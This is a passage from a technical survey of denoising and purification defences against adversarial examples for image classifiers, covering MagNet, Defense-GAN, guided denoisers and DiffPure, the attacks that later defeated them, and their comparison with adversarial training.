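The idea of cleaning adversarial images with a denoising autoencoder goes back to *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014). Gu and Rigazio trained four small MNIST classifiers, which mislabelled between 0.9% and 2.0% of ordinary digits. To attack a digit x, they searched for a perturbation r that minimised c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), where L is the classifier's loss for a wrong label l and c sets how strongly the search favours small changes. They tuned c to keep the perturbations small while fooling the classifier at least 99% of the time.

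They first tried blurring the images, then used autoencoders. The table gives the share of adversarial digits that two of the classifiers still got wrong after each treatment.

| Treatment | Network with two layers of 100 units | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| Light blur | 43.5% | 53.8% |
| Heavy blur | 62.8% | 43.8% |
| Denoising autoencoder, σ = 0.5 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
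| Denoising autoencoder, σ = 0.1 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Autoencoder trained on the same network's adversarial digits | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Although the denoising autoencoder was trained only on Gaussian noise, at σ = 0.1 it did nearly as well as an autoencoder trained on the attack itself. Training with stronger noise gave worse results, probably because the autoencoder then discarded more of the digit.

For the last row, Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave ordinary digits unchanged. The autoencoder also worked on perturbations computed against other classifiers. For example, training one on the small network's adversarial digits cut the convolutional network's error on digits made to fool it from 100% to 7.7%. Perturbations that fool different networks therefore seem to have much in common, at least on MNIST.

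Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as a single network. The average distortion needed to fool the small network fell from 0.084 without the autoencoder to 0.049 with it. For the convolutional network, it fell from 0.095 to 0.038. The autoencoder had removed nearly all the perturbations made against the classifier alone, but the combined system was easier to fool with new perturbations than the classifier alone had been. These figures are for the autoencoder trained on adversarial digits. They report the same weakness, without figures, in the autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise. They suggest that an autoencoder trained without regard to classification has blind spots of its own.

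### MagNet's detectors and cleaner

MagNet, from 2017, combines detection with cleaning and uses no adversarial images in training. On MNIST, Meng set the thresholds of the L1 and L2 error detectors so that each wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the validation images. MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it.

For CIFAR-10, Meng added the kind of detector that compares the classifier's output before and after cleaning, because a perturbation can change the classifier's answer while barely changing the reconstruction error. It measures the difference between the two lists of class probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

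JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ),

where M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ.

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can barely change even when the underlying scores change a lot, as Kim and colleagues later found with their median filter. Meng addressed this by dividing every raw score by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the leading class is 30 points ahead before reconstruction and 10 points ahead afterwards. With T = 1, the leading class's probability exceeds 99.99% both times, and the divergence is about 0.00002. With T = 10, its probability falls from 95% to 73%, and the divergence is 0.05, which is large enough to detect with a threshold.

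The CIFAR-10 version had one L1 error detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% and two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40 and a false positive rate of 1% each. Its denoising autoencoder had three small convolutional layers, none of which shrank the image. Meng trained it on very faint noise (σ = 0.025), so it cleaned images only lightly.

The defense lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The three CIFAR-10 detectors could together reject up to 2.5% of unaltered images, so false alarms may explain more than half of the 3.8-point drop.

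A stronger autoencoder can reduce accuracy far more. Behnia, Mirzaeian and colleagues (2020), in *Code-Bridged Classifier (CBC)*, placed denoising autoencoders in front of separately trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The combination classified even unaltered images very poorly. Behnia and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's own reconstruction error, which can push a clean image across a class boundary. Accuracy recovered once they retrained the classifier on the autoencoder's outputs, much as in Lin's tests on noisy photographs, but a defence for an existing classifier is meant to avoid retraining.

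### MagNet's results and how Meng counted them

Meng tested ten attacks on each dataset. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but computed every perturbation without the autoencoder. The L0 size in the last row is the number of pixels changed.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, smaller budget | 96.8% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
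| One gradient step, larger budget | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Repeated steps, L∞, smaller budget | 95.2% | 100.0% | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Repeated steps, L∞, larger budget | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Repeated steps, L2, smaller budget | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Repeated steps, L2, larger budget | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
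| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Meng counts a rejected adversarial image as a success, so the MagNet columns are not rates of recovered predictions. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labels only 90.6% of unaltered images correctly, so cleaning alone could hardly produce a score of 99.9% on attacked ones. The detectors must have rejected many of them. MagNet also scores higher on larger perturbations. For example, its score rises from 76.3% to 83.3% when the L2 budget doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Larger perturbations are harder to remove but easier to detect, so the score should rise if much of it comes from rejection.

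Several of the MNIST attacks were also weak. In six of the ten rows, the undefended classifier still labelled 72% to 97% of the images correctly. The larger L∞ budget on MNIST was 0.01, a thirtieth of what Qin and colleagues later used on the same dataset.

The L0 attack gave MagNet its lowest score on MNIST and its second lowest on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, explains that a denoiser may fail to remove an attack's changes when they are confined to a few pixels.

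In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tested a MagNet cleaner and counted only correct labels as successes. Their attacker took one gradient step, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, against a substitute trained to imitate the classifier. Over eight pairings of classifier and substitute on MNIST, accuracy averaged 50% with no defence and 64% with MagNet's cleaner. In one pairing, cleaning lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 67.6%. The perturbations were much larger than Meng's and the autoencoder was different, so scoring isn't the only reason for the gap between these results and Meng's. But MagNet's near-perfect scores did not show that its cleaner might recover so few labels.

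Samangouei and colleagues' own method, Defense-GAN, averaged 92% in the same test with the classifier unchanged. It uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture G(z) resembling the training images. To clean an image x, it searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. They found that searching for too long lowered accuracy on attacked images, because G(z) began to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

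On clothing pictures, average accuracy was 35% with no defence, 40% with MagNet's cleaner and 52% with Defense-GAN. The researchers note that perturbations this large make some of the clothes hard even for a person to recognise.

### Where cleaning stops and detection starts

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the minimum target for the wrong label's lead over the right one in raw score, so a higher κ produces a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake. Meng varied κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, and measured the cleaner and the detectors separately.

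At low confidence, the adversarial image stays close to ordinary images. The detectors register little abnormality, but the cleaner usually restores the label. At high confidence, the cleaner doesn't remove enough of the perturbation, but the detectors reject the image. Both results match the prediction from the two-coordinate example.

At intermediate values of κ, the cleaner has started to fail but the detectors still miss too many images, so the combined score dips. MagNet's score on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80% even at the dip, and on MNIST Meng saw no dip, with the score above 99% at every setting. Using two temperatures helps because the lower one works better on low-confidence attacks and the higher one on high-confidence attacks. The dip is still a weakness, since an attacker can find it by trying several values of κ, without knowing how the defence works.

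Defense-GAN shows a similar pattern. With classifiers trained on reconstructions, its accuracy on attacked images fell from 98.6% to 93.1% on digits and from 88.4% to 51.3% on clothing as the L∞ budget rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Detection by reconstruction error was difficult at very small budgets and improved as the budget grew.

### Perturbations that change fewer pixels

Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet in 2017 with an attacker who knew that it used an autoencoder. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that even an attacker who didn't know about the autoencoder could get past it.

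They used an attack called EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁,

where f measures how far the attack is from its goal and β sets the weight of the L1 penalty. After each step, the algorithm restores any pixel value that has moved from its original by β or less and shrinks the remaining changes by β. The perturbation therefore concentrates on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

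Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. An attack counted as successful if the image passed the detectors and the classifier mislabelled its reconstruction. At the best confidence setting, the L1-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the MNIST images and 80% of the CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary L2 attack succeeded on 10% and 52%, respectively.

The 52% is itself far worse than Meng's results, in which MagNet handled more than 80% of the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at every confidence setting. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and report that they couldn't match the original performance. Some of the attacks' success may come from this copy being weaker, but both attacks faced the same copy, so the large difference between them is still good evidence.

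The most successful attacks on MNIST had confidence settings of 15 or 20, and this copy of MagNet did score lower at settings between about 10 and 20. Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the MNIST version. The table gives the L1-based attack's highest success rate at any setting they tried.

| Version of MagNet | L1-based attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
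| Original design | 90.2% | 99.13% |
| With two divergence detectors added | 55.6% | 97.75% |
| With 256 filters per layer instead of 3 | 94.3% | 99.24% |
| With both changes | 66.3% | 97.55% |

Divergence detectors helped considerably but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by about 1.4 points. The larger autoencoder protected better against the L2 attack but slightly worse against the L1-based one. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the autoencoder raised the L1-based attack's best success rate from 80% to 94%. With the divergence detectors added, MagNet handled more than 96% of the L2 attacks on MNIST at every confidence setting, but the L1-based attack still succeeded more than half the time, so results from the L2 attack alone would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

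Meng acknowledged that the good results might have arisen because the best attacks of the time were not powerful enough.

### Leftover noise inside the classifier

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues moved the experiment to ImageNet photographs and found a reason why cleaning can fail even when the result looks good. They trained two networks to turn adversarial photographs back into the originals, using the L1 distance between pixels as the loss. One was a convolutional denoising autoencoder with a bottleneck, and the other was a U-net, which also has direct connections from the encoder to the decoder that let fine detail bypass the bottleneck. The U-net estimates the perturbation, and subtracting this estimate from the input gives the cleaned image.

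The classifier was Inception v3, a convolutional network, and the attacker computed the perturbations against it alone, not against the classifier and denoiser together. The distances in the table are average pixel differences from the original photograph, and the budgets limit the L∞ size of the perturbation.

| Cleaner | Distance at 16/255 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 16/255 |
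|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

At the larger budget, the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel difference between the attacked and original images, yet accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder's output was more than twice as far from the original as the U-net's, but the classifier labelled far more of its images correctly. At the smaller budget, the autoencoder doubled the distance from the original, from 0.0177 to 0.0359, but raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. Its bottleneck probably destroyed the fine pattern of the attack along with much of the photograph's detail. That loss of detail would also explain why accuracy fell by 18 points on unaltered images.

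To investigate, Liao and colleagues measured the disturbance at each layer of the classifier. If f_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l for the original photograph, and x′ is a changed version, the disturbance is

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ ÷ ‖f_l(x)‖.

On average over 30 adversarial photographs, cleaning by the U-net left a disturbance that was small at the pixels but grew with each layer of the classifier. At the top layer, it was close to that of the uncleaned photographs. Gaussian noise caused a much smaller disturbance there. The perturbation left after cleaning still pointed in directions to which the classifier is very sensitive. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes this "error amplification effect" as the weakness of conventional denoisers.

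To fix this, they kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the denoiser to minimise ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖, the distance between the classifier's activations for the cleaned image x̂ and the original x, instead of the pixel distance ‖x̂ − x‖. With the raw class scores as the activations, the same U-net gave 75.2% accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget, 69.2% at the larger one and 76.2% on unaltered photographs. An adversarially trained classifier of the same design scored 69.8%, 58.0% and 76.9% respectively.

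Photographs cleaned this way differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the uncleaned adversarial photographs did. Liao and colleagues conclude that the guided denoiser partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a new one that makes the classifier more likely to choose the right label.

The denoiser isn't tied to the classifier that guided its training. Used with a ResNet instead, it gave 71.7% at the larger budget, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, went further and guided an autoencoder with a separate network trained on ImageNet, using small greyscale images. Against PGD with a budget of 0.2, this gave 83.0% on MNIST and 38.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 83.3% and 42.2% that Sivamani lists for the method of Liao and colleagues. (The figures for the unprotected classifier are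 identical on the two datasets, which looks like a copying error.)

Guided training gives up one of MagNet's advantages, because the denoiser learns from adversarial images. Liao and colleagues trained it on 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 photographs, then tested it on the same two families of attack, which use either one gradient step or repeated steps. A 2017 competition tested their method more broadly, with 156 attacks submitted by other teams. Their entry came first of 107, scoring 0.953 against the runner-up's 0.924. The entry averaged four classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, so its score can't be attributed to the denoisers alone.

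Liao and colleagues call some of their attacks "white-box", but they state in a footnote that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) later presented photographs that fooled the guided denoiser and its classifier together, with no pixel value changed by more than 4/255.

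## Experiments with an attacker who knows the autoencoder

Placing an autoencoder r in front of a classifier f makes a larger classifier, f(r(x)), and an attacker who knows r looks for errors in that larger classifier directly. Gu and Rigazio's early experiments had already shown that the combination has errors of its own, since fooling it took smaller perturbations than fooling f alone.

When the attacker knows the autoencoder, the experiment tests whether any perturbation within the budget gets through, rather than whether the autoencoder removes a given perturbation. An autoencoder can remove every perturbation in a large collection and still let others through.

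Even an ideal denoising autoencoder can enlarge an attacker's change. For Gaussian noise, the slope of the ideal output r\*(x) equals the variance of the possible originals given x, divided by σ². When the possible originals are much alike, the slope is below 1 and the autoencoder shrinks any change. When x lies between two kinds of image, the possible originals are far apart and the slope can be well above 1. In the earlier example with clusters centred on −1 and 1 and σ = 0.3, the slope is about 0.3 inside either cluster but 5.6 at the midpoint. If an attacker moves an image from 1 to −0.1, the autoencoder outputs about −0.48, which increases the distance from the original from 1.1 to about 1.48.

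### MagNet's secret autoencoders

MagNet was meant to withstand only an attacker who doesn't know the autoencoders' weights. According to the summary in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), this attacker may know that MagNet is in place and may know the classifier's weights. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random, so that the attacker can't learn which one is in use.

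Carlini and Wagner kept to those terms by training their own autoencoders and never using the defender's. Each altered image had to pass MagNet's detectors and, after cleaning, make the classifier output a particular wrong label chosen at random. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations over 1,000 test images. It also covers APE-GAN, a similar defence whose cleaner is trained on adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN with full knowledge of its weights.

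| Defence | Dataset | Attacks that succeeded | Size without defence | Size with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Against MagNet, the attacker needed perturbations 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. These gains are small, since the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 still had an L2 size of only 0.45. That is below the usual budget of 0.5 and about a third the size of the faint noise (about 1.4) that MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder had learned to remove.

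Keeping the autoencoder secret did not work as a defense because separately trained autoencoders make similar errors, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found for classifiers. Choosing among several autoencoders at random fails for the same reason. Random choice would help only if a perturbation that gets past one autoencoder usually failed against the others.

Carlini and Wagner also measured how APE-GAN changed the attacked images. Their average distance from the originals rose from 4.3 before cleaning to 5.8 after, and faint lines that the attack had added became more pronounced. (The paper doesn't state which dataset these distances come from, and they are larger than any in the table.) APE-GAN was amplifying the perturbation, as the ideal autoencoder does between two clusters.

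### Hidden gradients

Researchers usually search for a network's errors by following its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the search may find nothing even though the errors exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of such gradients. Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. Random steps produce a different gradient every time. Long chains of computation can make the gradient shrink almost to zero or grow extremely large.

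They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all meant to resist informed attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. Two of the seven clean images with a generative model.

PixelDefend replaces an image with a more probable one nearby, using a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Its designers reported that an ordinary classifier with this defense had 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. They had ruled out testing an attack on the whole system because its gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with approximate gradients, and accuracy fell to 9%.

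Defense-GAN recovered most labels against an unaware attacker, but its accuracy on MNIST was 55% against one who knew the defense. Athalye and colleagues found that its generator can produce digits that are very close to real test digits but are misclassified. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these digits unchanged, so in principle the attack reduces its accuracy to 0%. The actual system resisted some attacks because its search for the closest output is imperfect and doesn't reliably return them unchanged.

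This shows a weakness in the idea behind all these cleaners, which is to move an altered image back to the surface where ordinary images lie. The surface a model learns can contain images that the classifier gets wrong, and cleaning is not designed to change images that are already on it.

Adversarial training held up much better in the same study. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacked images kept 47% accuracy at the 8/255 budget, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. Adding PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not improve the results further.

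They also list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- A single large step fools the system more often than many small ones.
- Attacks that ignore the gradient do better than attacks that use it.
- Some images resist even unlimited changes.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

Designers began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list of signs misses some cases, particularly with defences that add random noise.

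Athalye and colleagues also argue that a system is no more robust than another just because finding an error in it takes ten seconds instead of one. This applies directly to diffusion purification, where calculating the gradient takes a great deal of computation.

### What DiffPure promised

DiffPure, from 2022, appeared to hold up better against such an attacker. Nie and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for the RobustBench leaderboard, and let the attacker take the purifier into account. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, an ordinary classifier behind DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy, against 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design in their comparison. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the figures for ResNet-50 were 40.9% and 37.9%.

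DiffPure also seemed to protect against unforeseen kinds of perturbation, the main weakness of adversarial training. Nie and colleagues compared it with CIFAR-10 classifiers that had each trained on one kind of attack.

| Defence | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Slight warping of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L∞ attacks | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
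| Trained on warped images | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Nie and colleagues also tested a strong variational autoencoder in place of the diffusion model, using photographs of faces and an attack budget of 16/255. The classifier had to tell whether the person wore glasses. With the autoencoder, its accuracy was 99.4% on unaltered faces but 0.0% on attacked ones. With diffusion purification, its accuracy on attacked faces was 90.6%. The attack used only approximate gradients, so the figure for diffusion may be far too high, but the autoencoder's failure is conclusive because a stronger attack could not lower its accuracy any further.

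The same doubt applies to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. DiffPure runs its network many times in a row. Computing the exact gradient in the ordinary way takes too much memory because it requires storing the intermediate results of every run, so Nie and colleagues used an approximation that needs little memory.

### The re-tests

Lee and Kim (2023) re-examined these claims in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. According to *NADD*, they found that the approximation can overstate robust accuracy, and they got better gradients by cleaning in fewer, longer steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

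Du, Hill and Cai (2026) removed the memory problem in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* by storing only the image at each cleaning step and recomputing everything else when needed. This roughly doubles the time but gives the exact gradient. They credit DiffBreak (2024) and two 2025 papers with earlier progress in the same direction.

All results in the table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same ordinary classifier design. The third-to-last column gives the number of cleaning runs used for each decision during scoring.

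| Test | Figures from | Runs | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough stand-in for the cleaner's gradient | Du and colleagues | 1 | 89.2% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack, approximate gradient | Nie and colleagues | 1 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, later re-test | *NADD* | 1 | 90.1% | 63.1% |
| PGD, later re-test | *NADD* | 1 | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| PGD variant, exact gradient | Du and colleagues | 1 | 89.0% | 45.7% |
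| PGD variant, exact gradient | Du and colleagues | 50 | 93.3% | 42.8% |

Robust accuracy ranges from 43% to 80% depending on the test. Only the lowest figure is very informative about the defence, and even that is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured accuracy of 22% with ResNet-50 and 34% with a wider network, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported. They used only 100 photographs, so the 22% has a margin of error of about eight points, but the drop for ResNet-50 is too large to be due to chance. Accuracy fell less in the L2 tests. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, it went from the original 78.6% to 70.0% with a single cleaning run.

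An older kind of purifier fared much worse. It takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards images that a separate network scores as more ordinary. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.8% under attacks that used approximate gradients and 6.1% under attacks that used exact ones. Hill had helped to design this defence, so the result can't be blamed on a rival setting it up carelessly.

Du and colleagues also tested purifiers trained on different kinds of images from the classifier. With a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, accuracy was still 82.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 7.7% on attacked ones. With the same type of purifier trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images was 35.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images therefore doesn't reliably show whether a purifier suits its classifier.

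### Does randomness protect, or only hide the errors?

DiffPure adds fresh random noise each time it cleans an image, which Nie and colleagues regard as real protection. When they removed most of the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose slightly, to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Another possible explanation for that comparison is that the less random version was easier to test. The exact-gradient result for the fully random version, between 43% and 46%, is close to the 39.9%, so much of the original 31-point advantage may have come from the weakness of the test. Settling this would require running the exact-gradient test on the less random version too, and its accuracy might also fall.

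Earlier random defences give reason for suspicion. Athalye and colleagues examined one that resized and padded each photograph at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought a test over many more random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such a test and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

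Du and colleagues view a random purifier as giving each image a distribution of outputs. Averaging over that distribution defines a deterministic classifier, and its errors are the ones that matter. Averaging may make this classifier more robust than any single run, and the guarantees in the next section depend on that effect, but unpredictability alone does not provide protection.

Suppose the system labels an attacked image correctly in 40% of its runs. A test with one run per image has a 40% chance of getting that image right, but a majority vote over 50 runs has only about a 6% chance. For an image labelled correctly in 60% of runs, the vote raises the chance to about 90%. This is why accuracy in the last row of the table rose on unaltered images and fell on attacked ones.

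Whether one run or many is the fairer test depends on the application. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, an image that is classified correctly 60% of the time has about a 92% chance of being misclassified at least once in five attempts. A system that votes over many runs avoids this, but it needs more computation for each image.

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* originally reported that DiffPure kept 46.9% accuracy. Du and colleagues re-evaluated adversarial images from the same method with fresh random noise and got 55.5% with one run per image and 61.6% with 50. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time the defense fails in a random run. They also repeated one test three times on the same 60 images. The results were 48%, 57% and 58% with one run per image, but ranged only from 55% to 58% with 50.

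There is some evidence that a cleaner can resist informed attackers without randomness. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders built for image compression, which always give the same output for the same input. Some only keep the output close to the original pixels, while others also fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make it look like a real photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack tested was as follows.

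| Compression model | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |

Realism helped in every case. Räber and colleagues tested whether hidden gradients explained the difference by replacing the autoencoder's gradients with those of a trained imitation, and concluded that hidden gradients did not explain it. But their attacks usually ran for only ten steps, and they used only one kind of attack on MRIC, so the 39% is probably too high. At 16/255, no model in the table kept more than 8%.

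### Newer purifiers

Designers have since tried to recover the lost accuracy. Lee and Kim's own defence cleans each image eight times with gradually changing noise. According to *NADD*, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 55.8%, nine points higher than DiffPure's. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, not with one designed for the new system.

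NADD, from January 2026, adds much more noise than DiffPure and compensates by pulling the image back towards the input during denoising. It pulls towards a random point at a chosen distance from the input, near enough to preserve the object but far enough that the model doesn't rebuild the perturbation. The pull also has to stop before denoising ends. When it continued throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the output reproduced the attack. With the right settings, NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 59.5%. It cleans an ImageNet photograph in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's eight cycles on the same hardware.

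The paper's explanation of why its method works leaves some doubt. It suggests that extra noise helps partly by "deceiving white-box attacks", which use full knowledge of the defence, but also states that the method doesn't rely on hidden gradients. It leaves attacks tailored to NADD for future work.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, returned to reconstruction error, using a masked autoencoder, which hides some patches of an image and predicts them from the rest. The prediction error is higher for attacked images, apparently because the perturbation makes the network use the wrong patches. Their cleaner changes the image in small steps to lower this error. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 40.5% with an ordinary masked autoencoder and 50.6% with a diffusion model that also predicts hidden patches. Training the diffusion model further with the classifier's loss raised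 accuracy to 62.1%, with 93.1% on unaltered images.

In the same comparison, DiffPure kept 42.2%. ADBM and ADDT, the two 2025 systems that Du and colleagues credit with better testing, were also defences. ADBM kept 47.7%, and ADDT, which retrains DiffPure's diffusion model, kept 55.8%. The classifiers differed in size, so small differences between the scores mean little.

The 62.1% figure needs an independent check, because even an attack that uses the exact gradient may miss errors. At each step, the cleaner moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of a gradient. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its own gradient is zero there and gives an attacker no information. Athalye and colleagues include this fault in their list.

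Some recent papers report much higher accuracy. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 92% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 91% under PGD, using CLIP as the classifier. But its PGD test used only ten steps and averaged ten random samples, while Dou and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 samples. DiffPure's accuracy fell by only about one point in that PGD test, from 86.5% to 85.6%, but by more than 40 points in the exact-gradient tests, which used a different classifier. MANI-Pure's accuracy was also lower under the approximate-gradient attack (88.7%) than under PGD, which suggests that the PGD test missed errors that an attacker could cause.

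### Purification and adversarial training under equally hard tests

AutoAttack is a demanding test for a classifier without randomness, but it often overstates the robustness of diffusion purification. *NADD* lists an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 66.0% accuracy under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack. NADD itself has 59.5% under PGD and 71.1% under AutoAttack. Purification therefore looks almost eight points better than the adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack alone, but about four points worse when each defence is judged by its lower score.

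The same correction reverses the main comparison in *AMRM-Pure*. Under AutoAttack, Dou and colleagues' best purifier beat adversarially trained classifiers of the same design on all three datasets, but their own PGD results for it are much lower.

| Dataset, budget 8/255 | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | Best purifier, AutoAttack | Best purifier, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 75.8% | 62.1% |
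| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 35.7% | 40.1% | 29.9% |
| House numbers | 61.9% | 66.1% | 55.9% |

Judged by its lower score, the purifier is about level with the adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and roughly six points behind them on the other two datasets. Those classifiers had the advantage of a million extra training images, but larger ones do even better. Bunzel lists 75.3% for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 13 points above any purifier here that has faced a comparably hard test.

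On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD's reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.2%, against 39.1% for the best of four adversarially trained classifiers, all from 2021 or earlier. NADD is also much more accurate on unaltered photographs, at 76.2% against 63.9%. Its lead under attack is doubtful because it was measured with AutoAttack. Dou and colleagues measured 36.9% for their best purifier under PGD, and DiffPure's accuracy was 22% in the exact-gradient test.

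As of late 2026, purification has no established lead over adversarial training against the attack that the classifier trained on. Its advantage against other kinds of perturbation has held up better. Dou and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 60.8% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under exact-gradient attacks with an L2 budget of 1.0. This is lower than the 70.9% that Nie and colleagues reported with a different classifier, but still well above the 19.2% for the classifier trained on L∞ attacks and above the 47.8% for the one trained on L2 attacks. Purification also leaves the classifier unchanged, so a designer can combine the two defences. Nie and colleagues found that purifying images for an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy further, although they measured this with the approximate gradients that later proved too weak.

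## Mathematical guarantees for adding noise and then denoising

The robust accuracies in the previous section are only upper bounds. A system that puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier can also have a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against every attack of a given size. For this guarantee, the system has to add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and take a vote over the classifier's predictions.

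### Voting over noisy copies

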